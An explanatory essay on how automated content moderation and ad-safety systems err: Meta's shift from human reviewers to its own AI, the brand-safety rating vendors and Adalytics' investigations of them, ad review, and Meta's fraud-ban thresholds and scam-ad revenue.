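Even simple counts can be wrong. Meta first reported six Danish-speaking moderators for late 2023 and later corrected this to 25. Snap replaced its February report about a month later with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). A company that can miscount its moderators by a factor of four may also get recall wrong, which is harder to measure. I would not use the error rates in these reports to rank platforms, still less their suppliers.

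Appeals provide a rough check on how often moderation decisions are wrong. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems since the DSA gave them the right, and that platforms reversed 30 percent, or about 50 million. That is not the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and many who have one never appeal.

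Reversals on appeal can show that a platform missed its own precision target. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* proposes a test that needs only two counts from a company's records, removals and reversals. Suppose a platform removes 2 million posts and has promised a precision of 99 percent, which allows 20,000 wrongful removals. If it reverses 26,000 removals on appeal, it has missed the target, whatever its expert audit found. If it reverses 12,000, the test can't show whether it met the target, because nobody knows how many wrongful removals were never appealed.

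The test works only if the platform has declared a target, and it becomes circular if the platform defines an error as a decision it reversed. It also assumes that the reversals were right. The paper warns against a variant that raises an alarm when reversals exceed the number of errors the expert audit allows for. That result would show that the audit was inaccurate, not that moderation had got worse. Regulators could run the simpler test cheaply if they required every platform to publish a target along with its results.

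### How Meta replaced reviewers with its own AI

Meta had been preparing the change for some time. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes a 2025 post in which Meta claimed that language models were already outperforming humans "for select policy areas".

*Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, March 2026) set out the company's plan to rely less on vendors and more on advanced AI. Accenture was one of the vendors that had supplied it with reviewers, according to Bloomberg. Meta said that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught twice as many violations as its review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60 percent. It also said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta promised to deploy them over the next few years, once they consistently performed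 better than its existing methods.

By June, Meta had automated about half of review requests and was aiming for 90 percent or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (2026). The title of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) overstates the target, which is a share of requests in certain categories, not staff.

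Meta told the Financial Times that its models made 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10 percent more violations. According to The Decoder, the newspaper expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputed that cost was the reason. Contractors were already losing their jobs. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that the rollout was too fast for so little oversight.

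In August, Reuters reported that Meta executives had considered cutting many teams by as much as 60 percent as part of a much broader plan to replace employees with AI (carried by bdnews24 as *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, 2026). Meta laid off 10 percent of its employees in May, but called off a second round planned for November after staff rebelled and internal data suggested that AI agents weren't delivering the productivity gains the company had hoped for. The article concerns office work in general, so it is weak evidence about moderation, but it casts doubt on Meta's promise to strengthen its internal workforce as it dropped vendors.

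A series of public errors followed during elections. Wallace reports that President Lula's campaign in Brazil complained that Meta had restricted sharing of some of his posts, and that its automatic translation had changed an insult calling his opponent a "future prisoner" to "future president". In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition for about 90 minutes on a day of demonstrations. Meta blamed its automated systems for these errors, but not all of them are evidence against the new moderation models, because translation is a different product and Meta eventually attributed the No Kings suspension to its network security systems.

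In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the shift had been "a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), an account of that story, describes "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and AI that misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. Employees also said that users had more trouble than before getting such mistakes fixed. Meta denied that its moderation was biased and said that in its latest tests, AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Meta had given the same two figures in June, so either the systems had not improved in five months or it was repeating an old result.

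TikTok has also been cutting its human reviewers. The Danish centre found that the number of Danish-speaking moderators at TikTok fell from 27 in 2023 to 11 in late 2025, although the centre estimates that under-18s account for 43 percent of exposure time on the platform in Denmark.

### Why the Meta figures cannot be compared

The 60 percent figure from March comes from early tests on one kind of content, while the 13 percent figure from June is an average over an unspecified range of content. The difference between them therefore doesn't establish a decline, and the employees' accounts don't prove that both figures are false.

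Both figures are also relative to an error rate that Meta did not publish. If human reviewers are wrong in 10 percent of cases, as Zuckerberg's old estimate suggests, an AI that makes 13 percent fewer mistakes is wrong in 8.7 percent, or 870,000 of every 10 million decisions. If reviewers are wrong in 2 percent of cases, the AI is wrong in 1.74 percent, or 174,000 of every 10 million.

A lower rate of mistakes can also hide a much smaller fall in their number. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts for sexual solicitation, 100 of them wrongly. An AI that caught twice as many real violations would correctly remove 1,800. If it also cut the share of wrongful removals by 60 percent, from 10 percent to 4, it would remove 1,875 posts in all, 75 of them wrongly. The error rate has fallen by 60 percent, but only a quarter fewer people have lost a post for no reason. If the AI is cheap enough for Meta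 to review far more posts than before, the number of people wrongly affected could even go up. (Meta may define its rate of mistakes differently, in which case the sum comes out differently too.)

The evidence against Meta consists of reported cases, without an overall error rate. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. But some of those takedowns may have been justified, and the number may have risen partly because more people learned where to report them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) also describes wrongful account closures without giving an overall rate.

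Both sides could be right, because an AI that beats human reviewers on average can still do worse than them on political posts in Portuguese, which would hardly affect the average. Its mistakes may also come in batches, since the same model judges similar posts the same way, while tired human reviewers make more varied mistakes. To settle this, Meta would have to give its reviewers and its AI the same random sample of posts and have experts judge the decisions without knowing which came from the AI. It would then have to publish both kinds of error by language and type of content, and report outsourced reviewers separately from its own staff, because it is mostly replacing the outsourced ones.

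### Whether moving the work in-house closes the accountability gap

If the marketplace in the tackle seller's case trained its own model, wrote its own rule and did its own reviews, every possible cause of the error would lie with the marketplace, not a vendor. Its duties under the DSA would cover the whole decision. This would make it easier to decide whom to hold responsible.

The gain is incomplete at Meta, which until recently ran part of its moderation on Google's Gemini, according to The Decoder. For a while, Meta was replacing outside reviewers with an outside model. Its switch to its own model, Muse Spark, removes its reliance on that supplier too. Smaller platforms will mostly keep buying moderation models from suppliers.

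I think bringing the work in-house mostly removes one of the parties involved without making errors easier to discover. Meta owned every part of the system that kept deleting the Colombian police cartoon, yet the image came out of the bank only after an outside board stepped in. Some of what the public knows about moderation comes from vendor employees who talked to researchers or went to court, and replacing them with a model removes that source. When one company writes the rule, runs the model, grades its accuracy and hears the appeal, outsiders have no one else's records to check its account against.

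Brazil's election dispute shows that getting an explanation can take a lot of pressure even when everyone agrees on who is responsible. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally, under threat of a fine of about $98,000 a day, and required it to explain how its AI tool treated content about each of them. Meta responded with a list of 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. The electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta had still not fully complied, in part because it had not provided the explanation of the AI tool.

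## How brand-safety vendors rate pages and block ads

Advertisers seldom choose the web pages where their ads appear. When a reader opens a page, software auctions the advertising space on it within milliseconds, and the winner's ad loads with the rest of the page. A toymaker can buy space on thousands of sites this way without anyone at the company looking at any of them, so it pays a vendor such as DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science (IAS) to check the pages.

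The industry already had guidelines for checking ad placements in 2012, but Luís Rijo, who runs the advertising technology news site PPC Land, writes in *Explaining brand safety* (2026) that the term "brand safety" took hold only in 2017. That year, the Times of London reported that ads for large brands were running beside extremist videos on YouTube, and more than 250 advertisers suspended their spending. The placements embarrassed the advertisers and also helped fund the videos, because part of the price of an ad goes to whoever published the material next to it.

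### Three checks on one page

Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article headlined "Swans recover after ban on lead shot", and a toymaker wants to keep its ads off pages about weapons.

Before the ad auction, the vendor's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, reads the article, and a classifier assigns it a category and usually a risk level. This has to happen in advance because the auction ends before any software could analyse the page. Early tools only matched keywords against the page's address and text, while newer ones also analyse images, video, sound and tone. A good classifier should file an article about swans under wildlife, but a poor one may file it under arms and ammunition because it contains the word "shot".

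Pre-bid filtering happens when a reader opens the article. An advertising exchange sends out a bid request, a short message that describes the ad space for sale and gives the page's address. The toymaker bids through a program called a demand-side platform (DSP). The DSP looks up the address in a stored copy of the vendor's ratings (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining pre-bid filtering*). If the rating falls outside the toymaker's settings, the DSP doesn't bid.

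If the DSP bids and wins, the ad arrives wrapped in the vendor's code, which performs post-bid verification. The code runs on the reader's device, checks the content around the ad, and either reports that content to the advertiser or blocks the ad before it shows.

A page that the vendor has never crawled has no rating. In Google's DSP, Display & Video 360, the IAS settings let buyers block every unrated address. The swan article is unrated when the newspaper publishes it, so a toymaker that leaves this option off is bidding on a page the vendor hasn't checked. Turning it on carries little risk for the toymaker, which can advertise elsewhere, but the newspaper loses those bids until the vendor crawls the page, and most people may read a news story before then.

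A filter can miss even a rated page, because the bid request may contain only part of the page's address. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an American trade body, explains the problem in *Understanding Brand Safety & Brand Suitability in a Contemporary Media Landscape* (2020), a guide from a working group co-chaired by executives of IAS and DoubleVerify. In one example, the auction showed only "espn.com", while the full address led to an article about a basketball player's shooting streak. The filter may then have to rely on a rating for the whole site. The code that runs with the ad usually receives more of the address, but browsers increasingly hide the full address from it too. In the guide, the IAB asked vendors to disclose how often they could see only the site's name.

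### Why the publisher doesn't see the rating

Bid requests follow a common format called OpenRTB, which has no standard field for a safety or suitability rating. Sellers can use other fields to block certain advertisers or kinds of advertising from their own pages. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining brand suitability*, reports that vendors and DSPs connect through private interfaces instead. The rating reaches the DSP as a "segment", a label that the advertiser can switch on for a campaign.

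The arrangement suits the vendors commercially because advertisers pay for ratings. A bid request goes to many bidders, so including a rating in it would give the rating to buyers who hadn't paid. Advertisers would also have to trust the seller's side to pass the rating on unaltered. But the newspaper receives fewer bids for the swan article and can't tell from the auction whether, for example, the toymaker ran out of budget or blocked the page.

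Vendors generally charge for pre-bid filtering only when the advertiser wins the auction, so a vendor earns nothing from a page it blocks but still collects its fee for one it wrongly passes. This gives it a reason not to block too much, although advertisers who fear a scandal push it to block more.

The large social platforms don't send out open bid requests. Instead, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok offer advertisers their own settings and apply vendor-supplied lists of content to avoid. An advertiser may therefore have one set of ratings for the open web and a different set on each platform, under similar names.

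### The floor and the risk tiers

In September 2020 the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a group that the World Federation of Advertisers had founded the year before, published a framework that gave the industry a shared vocabulary. It had 11 categories of content, including adult material, arms and ammunition, hate speech, illegal drugs and terrorism. In each category it described a floor and three tiers of risk above it:

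| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Floor | Content unfit for any advertiser |
| High risk | Glamorised or gratuitous depictions |
| Medium risk | Dramatic depictions in entertainment, and breaking news or opinion |
| Low risk | Educational, informative or scientific treatment, and news features |

The floor corresponds to brand safety and the tiers to brand suitability. Rijo gives the example of an airline that excludes high- and medium-risk content in the death, injury and military conflict category. Its ads can run beside a feature about aviation safety but not live footage of a crash. The same airline might accept all three tiers for online piracy, which does its business no particular harm.

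The framework is voluntary, according to WFA's *Inventory Tier Mapping Documents* (2023), and each vendor decides how to implement it in software. DoubleVerify's 2021 version had 13 categories and 89 settings. A later edition of GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* added misinformation, which it limited to falsehoods "directly connected to user or societal harm". A classifier can find the word "ammunition" in an article fairly easily, but determining whether a false claim is connected to harm is much harder.

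Breaking news counts as medium risk under this scheme, whatever its quality. An advertiser that excludes medium-risk content about military conflict therefore also blocks careful reports from a war zone, even if the vendor classifies every page correctly. Publishers complain about over-blocking both in this case and when a page is misclassified, but only misclassification is the vendor's mistake. If the rating is right, the complaint should go to the advertiser or the people who wrote the tiers.

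### What Adalytics found in 2024

In August 2024 the research firm Adalytics published the best-known outside test of these systems. It had been reviewing a multinational brand's ads at the request of the brand's head of global media. The brand's agency, DSP and vendor had all said its campaigns were 100 percent safe, but its ads appeared on pages with obscene titles.

In Adalytics' wider investigation, *“AI” brand safety technology*, marketers from several large brands reviewed a collection of web pages and picked out those they would consider unsafe. Most were on Fandom, a site where users write encyclopedias about games, films and television series. Adalytics then recorded which ads appeared on these pages and examined their code. It also used URLScan, a service whose bot visits web pages and archives everything that loads, including the ads.

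Many of the ads contained code from DoubleVerify or IAS. The code alone did not prove that an advertiser was paying for brand safety, since the same vendors also measure whether people can see an ad and whether the visitor is a bot. But some ads also contained an encoded record of what the advertiser was paying for. Adalytics decoded the text and found entries such as "charge-maxDoubleVerifyBrandSafety", which was in an Ikea ad on a page whose title called for lynching Black people. An ad for the writing tool Grammarly, with a similar charge for IAS's service, appeared on a page that repeated a racial slur 5,861 times. Under IAB's guide, hate speech against a protected group is unfit for any advertising.

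Adalytics could also see some of the ratings, because IAS sells publishers a tool that fetches them before the auction starts, and the archive had kept the tool's replies. The tool rated pages from "very low" to "high" in seven categories, which Adalytics identified from abbreviations such as "vio" and "adt". A page whose title was a racial slur in decorative letters got "very low" in all seven, as did a page titled "Child pornography". Fandom's pages had sent IAS their complete addresses, so shortened addresses can't explain these results. But the classifier did rate at least one pornographic page "high" for adult content.

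The same tool gave some strange ratings to ordinary journalism. It rated a CNN article about a Blue Origin space capsule "high" for adult content, a Reuters article about an antitrust case against Apple "medium" for hate, and an article about pumpkin spice lattes "medium" for alcohol. In ten of the 12 months from April 2023 to March 2024, the archive held at least one visit on which the tool rated the Washington Post's front page "medium" for violence. That rating may well have been right, because front pages often report violence, but an advertiser that excluded medium risk would have been unable to advertise anywhere on the page.

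The report shows that serious errors happened in both directions, but not how often. Adalytics searched for bad pages and used whatever records it could get, so its examples can't be turned into an error rate. It acknowledged that an advertiser might have paid for a filter and then chosen very permissive settings, or that somebody might have refunded the money later. Permissive settings seem unlikely to explain every case, since Adalytics saw ads from hundreds of brands and from several of the largest agency groups. They also can't explain the "very low" ratings, which IAS assigned before any advertiser's settings applied.

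Adalytics has a commercial interest in findings like these because it reviews ad placements for advertisers and gains business when the usual vendors look unreliable. But it published the pages' addresses and links to many of the archived visits, so readers can check much of the evidence themselves.

Several media buyers told Adalytics that they couldn't do such checks themselves because their vendors reported results by site, not by page. The report suggests questions for buyers to ask, including how long a vendor takes to rate a new article ("5 minutes, 5 hours, 5 days, or 5 weeks") and how often its classifier flags safe pages or misses unsafe ones. Large advertisers had apparently been paying for these filters for years without knowing such basic facts about them.

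### Ads on a site known to host abuse images

In late 2024, Adalytics was studying how US government ads reached bots instead of people. While looking for examples in URLScan's archive, it came across a page that carried ads and appeared to show explicit imagery of a young child. The page was from an image-hosting service that uses the addresses imgbb.com and ibb.co. Adalytics closed the page and reported it to the FBI and child protection organisations. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later examined a number of the images Adalytics had reported and believed they met Canada's legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

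Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website*, published in early 2025, describes a site whose design seems to make its pages very hard to rate. Anyone could upload an image without an account, set it to delete itself later, and hide it from search engines. If no other page linked to an image, a crawler might have had no way to find it before the first ad appeared beside it. The site had more than 40 million page views a month.

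Adalytics reviewed thousands of archived visits from 2017 to 2024. Ads from Mastercard, Starbucks, Save the Children, the US Department of Homeland Security and many others had appeared on the site, often beside adult pornography. Several of the ads on explicit pages contained code from DoubleVerify or IAS. On one page with a picture from an online sex game, Adalytics recorded 197 video ads for the betting company FanDuel and the National Football League, which apparently contained DoubleVerify's code.

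Multiple large advertisers told Adalytics that their vendors had marked 100 percent of the measured ads on the two addresses as safe or suitable. The archive showed some of these advertisers' ads beside explicit sexual content. Most images on the site may have been harmless, so a rate close to 100 percent could have been accurate, but exactly 100 percent could be accurate only if the vendors had not measured the ads on the explicit pages. Neither the advertisers nor Adalytics could determine whether that was the case, because the buying software showed advertisers how many ads had run on ibb.co but not on which pages.

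The evidence on the vendors' conduct is weaker than the headlines suggested. Adalytics didn't publish the advertisers' reports, and it warned readers not to assume that the vendors had failed to flag the content. Some of the code may only have counted views. An advertiser could also have received a warning and kept its ads running.

Advertisers and their vendors could have avoided this site without recognising any of its images, however. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had notified the site of abuse material twice in 2021, five times in 2022 and 20 times in 2023, and had published those counts. Reddit users had complained for years that Reddit blocked links to it. Several buying platforms, including The Trade Desk, never appeared in the archived ads, perhaps because they had excluded the site. A vendor could have used the center's annual reports to exclude it for all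 its customers.

### How the vendors responded

In a statement that mentions an inquiry from two US senators, IAS said it had since compared five years of the center's reports with its own block lists. It said the lists already covered more than 350 of the sites in those reports, and that it was adding new ones to a list that applies to every advertiser's campaign. It also arranged to use the Internet Watch Foundation's lists of abuse material.

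IAS also pointed out that since 2023 it had offered a category for sites with unmoderated user uploads, which kept ads off the image host or flagged them there. Advertisers had to know about the category and switch it on, and about 1,100 campaigns used it in 2024. After the report, IAS said it would notify every customer on its Signal platform to activate it. An advertiser who had bought "brand safety" might reasonably have expected that protection to be on already.

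The statement's other main change was page-level reporting, which customers of IAS's suitability product now get by default. It covers content "that we label as unsafe or unsuitable". An advertiser can use it to find pages that IAS blocked by mistake, such as the swan article, but not pages that IAS wrongly passed. If IAS had marked every measured ad on the image host as safe, the new report would have listed none of the host's pages. To find such errors, an advertiser needs the addresses of the pages that passed, or at least a random sample of them.

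In the same month as the report, DoubleVerify released a product that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content on Facebook and Instagram, with hourly updates to its lists of content to avoid, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Expands Content Monitoring After Report Cites Tech*. The product may be useful there, but it doesn't address an image host on the open web. In June 2026 the company introduced a "cognitive engine" that connects its ratings to the software running an advertiser's campaigns, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Makes Brand Safety Agentic, Deploys 'Cognitive Engine'* (2026). A closer connection could speed up corrections, but it could equally spread a wrong rating before anyone reviews it.

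Some pages pass because they contain nothing that the categories cover. A site full of machine-written recipes, for example, may have no violence, hatred or pornography, so a filter can correctly rate it as safe while the advertiser pays for space that is worth very little. According to the caption to Rijo's guide to brand safety, filters passed over 70 percent of "AI slop" (machine-made junk) as top grade. Any such figure depends heavily on the choice of pages and on what "top grade" means.

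### How filters block the news

Keyword lists cause the crudest mistakes. IAB's guide describes a list containing "shooting" that blocked an article about shooting stars, and cites a news organisation's complaint that excluding "shot" blocks its entire sports section. Keyword lists also miss pages they are meant to block. One containing "death" and "drunk driving" let through an article about a woman killed in a crash with a suspected drunk driver, because neither phrase was in the page's address.

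Errors increase during big news events. When the coronavirus reached Italy in February 2020, the share of ads that Vodafone's filters blocked there tripled. The company then added software that judged whether an article was negative and exempted some news home pages, and the number of blocked ads immediately fell by 49 percent. During the protests after the police killing of George Floyd that summer, some brands added "protest", "George Floyd" and even "black people" to their blocklists. Such a list takes ad revenue from a magazine written for Black readers, though the advertiser may only have meant to avoid pictures of riots.

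According to the guide, around 20 percent of the pages that keyword tools flag are safe. One large advertiser it describes spends over $1 billion a year and normally sees 1 percent of its ads flagged, rising to 8 to 10 percent when sensitive events dominate the news. If all ads cost the same, 1 percent is about $10 million a year, and at the 20 percent error rate, $2 million of that is flagged wrongly. If the flag rate stayed at 8 to 10 percent for a whole year, the wrongly flagged ads would be worth $16 million to $20 million.

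Those calculations probably understate the errors at busy times. When a word such as "coronavirus" suddenly appears in every newspaper, most of the extra flags will fall on ordinary reporting, and the share of wrong flags should rise above 20 percent. The guide also says that 98 percent of keywords never need to go from monitoring to blocking, because the content next to them turns out to be safe. That is hard to reconcile with a 20 percent error rate unless a small number of words produce most of the flags. IAS and DoubleVerify, which helped write the guide, had a commercial interest in its conclusions because they sell the more sophisticated analysis it recommends in place of simple keyword lists.

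The value of wrongly flagged ads differs from what publishers lose, because a flagged ad may still run. The advertiser in the guide mostly monitored its keywords instead of blocking them. When an advertiser does refuse to bid, another may take the space. If the toymaker would have paid the newspaper $6 per thousand views and the next bidder pays $4, the newspaper loses $2, not $6. But if many advertisers use the same vendor and settings, they all refuse to bid, and the best remaining bid may be $1, which raises the loss to $5.

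In early research by Peer39, which sells page ratings, advertisers had 18.7 percent more news space to buy when they accepted medium-risk news about death instead of blocking crime and death altogether, MediaPost reported in 2021. Peer39 was promoting the less restrictive setting at the time, and more space for sale doesn't translate directly into more income. Still, a single broad category can apparently remove a substantial part of the news from an advertiser's reach, mostly for reasons the advertiser wouldn't defend if it saw the articles.

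### Who pays for each error

The cost of a mistake depends on its direction and on when the vendor makes it.

| Error | Advertiser | Publisher | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe page passes | Pays for the ad and risks its reputation | Receives the money | Earns its fee |
| A harmless page fails before the bid | Pays nothing but reaches fewer readers | Loses a bid | Earns no pre-bid fee |
| A harmless page fails after the bid | Usually pays for space it can't use | Usually gets paid, but may lose later bids | Usually earns its measurement fee |

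According to IAB's guide, ads are commonly blocked after the bid because the page's full address often becomes available too late to check beforehand. The advertiser then pays for the space even if only a blank or default ad appears in it. The guide advises buyers to use what they learn from these blocks to avoid the same publishers in future. A wrong block can therefore reduce a newspaper's income for months, even though the newspaper is still paid for the blocked ad.

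Advertisers are also much more likely to hear about an ad that ran on the wrong page than about one that was wrongly blocked. If the toymaker's ad appears next to pornography, somebody may send the company a screenshot, but nobody reports that its ad is missing from the swan article. IAB's guide does recommend that advertisers who are only avoiding unsuitable content treat a wrong block as the worse mistake, because it limits how many people they can reach. But the toymaker can usually reach those people on another site, and the newspaper has a harder time replacing the advertiser.

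Publishers don't buy the ratings that cost them ad revenue, but they may buy other services from the same vendors. Adalytics found in the companies' financial filings that IAS earned $15.7 million from publishers in the first quarter of 2024, and that DoubleVerify earned $45.5 million from the selling side in all of 2023. This is a modest part of the business. DoubleVerify's total revenue was $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026). A newspaper that pays for IAS's publisher tool can see its ratings before the auction, but it doesn't decide which ratings an advertiser will reject. A newspaper that can't afford the tool may have to guess its ratings.

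IAB's working group recognised the problem in 2020. Its guide said every publisher on an advertiser's plan should have the same data and the same details about how a vendor had categorised its content. With that information, the newspaper could show the toymaker that the article was about swans.

### Checking ads in ChatGPT

The same vendors are now moving into advertising inside chatbots. On October 5, 2026, IAS announced that it was measuring the safety and suitability of ads in ChatGPT for a small group of advertisers. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, reports that IAS says the service can be used to check how ads fit its categories, judge ChatGPT as a place to advertise, and track ChatGPT's quality over time. IAS described reports to advertisers, not a filter that blocks ads. It gave no price, start date or number of participants, and didn't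 explain how the measurement works. Two days later, DoubleVerify had a similar pilot with OpenAI in development, according to Rijo (2026), in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*.

The method matters more here than on the web, because a chatbot writes each answer on request and there is no page to rate before an ad appears below it. Advertisers supply hints about the subjects they want, and OpenAI matches the ads to conversations, which it has said it keeps private from advertisers. IAS might receive data from OpenAI, run its own code inside ChatGPT, or test a sample of conversations. All three would probably require the cooperation of OpenAI, which also sells the advertising space.

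An outside check like Adalytics' would be much harder for ChatGPT conversations. Anyone could compare the Fandom pages with IAS's ratings, and URLScan had kept copies of pages on the image host. But outsiders can't open another person's conversation, so if IAS rates one wrongly, only OpenAI and perhaps IAS will have the evidence.

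## How advertisements are checked before they run

Brand-safety ratings protect advertisers from unsuitable pages. Platforms and publishers also check the advertisements, to protect viewers from scams, illegal goods and malicious code. The two checks are independent, since an ad for a fraudulent investment scheme can appear beside a harmless recipe.

### From submission to approval

Suppose the tackle seller wants to advertise her lead sinkers on Facebook. She uploads a photo and a line of text, chooses an audience and adds a link to her shop. Meta bans ads for ammunition, so a classifier could mistake her sinkers for ammunition, as happened on the marketplace.

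Software checks the ad first, usually within 24 hours, according to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. It may look at the ad's images, video, text and targeting, and at the landing page it links to. Google's *About the ad review process* describes a similar check that also covers the advertiser's keywords. Google's software considers the advertiser too, including the account's age and patterns in its behaviour, according to *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026). By the end of 2025, it was reviewing most Responsive Search Ads, a common type of text ad, the moment advertisers submitted them.

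The platform may also ask for proof of identity. Meta decides whether to ask based partly on where the ad will appear, what it sells and whether the advertiser has broken rules before. Meta (2026) said in March that verified advertisers brought in 70 percent of its ad revenue and that it wanted to reach 90 percent by the end of the year. For some products, advertisers also need approval from an outside firm. A clinic that wants to advertise addiction treatment to Americans on Facebook needs a certificate from LegitScript before it can apply to Meta for permission, so a mistake by LegitScript could block the clinic before Meta reviews any of its ads.

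People review only some ads. According to Social Media Today, Facebook said in 2021 that it relied on human reviewers more for second reviews, which advertisers request after a rejection, than for first reviews. Some of these reviewers work for contractors, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech, 2026), which summarized reporting by the Financial Times. Meta's advertising standards mention manual review but don't name the firms that supply it.

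If Meta rejects the tackle seller's ad, she can edit it or ask for another review. Meta can also recheck an approved ad at any time while it is running. One reason to recheck ads is cloaking, in which a scammer shows the platform's software an innocent landing page and sends everyone else to a different one. Meta's *Circumventing systems* policy forbids cloaking, but Meta can enforce it only after someone finds the hidden page.

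### Scanning ads for publishers and exchanges

A newspaper that sells ad space through automated auctions has no review desk like Meta's. The winning ad arrives from an exchange a fraction of a second before the reader sees it, so nobody at the newspaper has checked it. Publishers and exchanges therefore pay ad-quality vendors, such as GeoEdge and Confiant, to look for scams, malicious code and ads that break the publisher's rules.

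Before an ad runs, or soon after it starts, these vendors can load it in browsers set up to look like ordinary phones and computers in different countries, follow its link and record what its code does. The disguise is necessary because cloaking software tries to recognise scanners. Vendors can also run a script on the newspaper's page to stop ads from sending the reader to another site without a click.

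The same ad may also carry code from DoubleVerify or IAS that checks the page for the advertiser. If the ad-quality vendor blocks a legitimate ad, the advertiser loses an audience because of a firm it didn't hire. Readers who see a scam the vendor missed will probably blame the newspaper, because its name is at the top of the page.

### How certain Meta had to be

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95 percent certain that the advertiser was committing fraud, according to internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained. The documents give the most detailed public account of how a platform sets its threshold for advertisers. Jeff Horwitz's first report on them, published in November 2025, is reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

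To see what such a threshold does, suppose a platform's software assigns a 97 percent probability of fraud to each of 1,000 advertisers, 90 percent to each of another 1,000, and 70 percent to each of a third 1,000. If those probabilities are accurate, 2,570 of the 3,000 are scammers and 430 are honest.

| Threshold for a ban | Scammers banned | Honest advertisers banned | Scammers left |
|---|---|---|---|
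| 95 percent | 970 | 30 | 1,600 |
| 85 percent | 1,870 | 130 | 700 |
| 65 percent | 2,570 | 430 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 85 percent stops nine more scammers for each additional honest business it bans. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the two harms compare. Let L be the harm of banning an honest advertiser and H the harm of leaving a scammer active. If the probability of fraud is q, a ban does less expected harm than inaction when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × L. The expected harms are equal at q = L ÷ (L + H), so a platform that sets the threshold at 95 percent is treating one wrongful ban as 19 times as harmful as leaving one scammer active.

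That valuation would be strange if it counted the victims' losses in full, because an honest business can appeal and resume advertising, while money sent to a scammer is often gone for good. Meta did charge likely scammers below the threshold more to win an ad auction, which the documents called "penalty bids". If an honest rival bid $10, for example, a suspected scammer might have to offer $13 to beat it. Scammers would then win fewer auctions and make less from the ones they won, while Meta would collect more for each scam ad that still ran. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said tests after the change found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall, so the penalty doesn't seem to have made Meta money on balance.

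With a penalty, a business with a 70 percent score pays more for its ads even if it has done nothing wrong, and it may never find out why. Meta's advertising standards describe reviews for rejected ads and restricted accounts, so such a business has no obvious decision to appeal.

Besides the thresholds, Meta's own rules were an obstacle to removing scams. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23 percent broke its rules. The rest, including promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A more sensitive classifier wouldn't have helped with those, because the rules allowed them.

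### What the documents said about money

In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which earned it about $7 billion a year. (The 15 billion counts every time an ad appeared on someone's screen, so it can't be compared with the 159 million scam ads that Meta says it removed in 2025.)

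A February 2025 document barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, about $135 million, in the first half of that year. Over the same six months, the higher-risk scam ads would have earned about $3.5 billion at the estimated rate. If no other ads had replaced them, the team would have reached its limit after removing about 4 percent of them by value. Other advertisers would have taken much of the space, so the team could have removed more.

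The limit also counted honest ads that the team blocked by mistake, which gave the team a reason to be accurate. But even a perfectly accurate team would have had to stop blocking ads when it reached the limit.

Meta disputed much of this. Stone said the documents gave "a selective view", that the 10 percent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. Stone gave no corrected estimate, but early in 2026 a Meta security manager, Rima Amin, told an advertising conference that real scams might have made up 3 to 4 percent of revenue in 2024. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) put that at $5 billion to $7 billion. This is less than half of the $16 billion, but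 the upper end is close to the $7 billion that the documents attributed to higher-risk scam ads alone.

### How protection from mistakes helped scammers

Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies, and it gave their accounts a safeguard known internally as "mistake prevention". Meta often took down an ordinary advertiser's ad as soon as software flagged it, but a flagged ad from one of these agencies kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. The safeguard would have protected honest exporters from classifier errors, but according to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

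The agencies shared their accounts with smaller resellers, some of which rented them to anyone. Horwitz tested this by asking three resellers to run ads that offered a return of 10 percent a week. He told them he didn't intend to follow Meta's rules, and none refused. Setting up each account cost $30 or less, and the ads began to go live within 20 minutes. They ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people, and Meta's software suggested improving them with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" In an earlier test without an agency account, Meta's systems had shut flagged ads down immediately. One reporter's test can't measure how often such ads get through.

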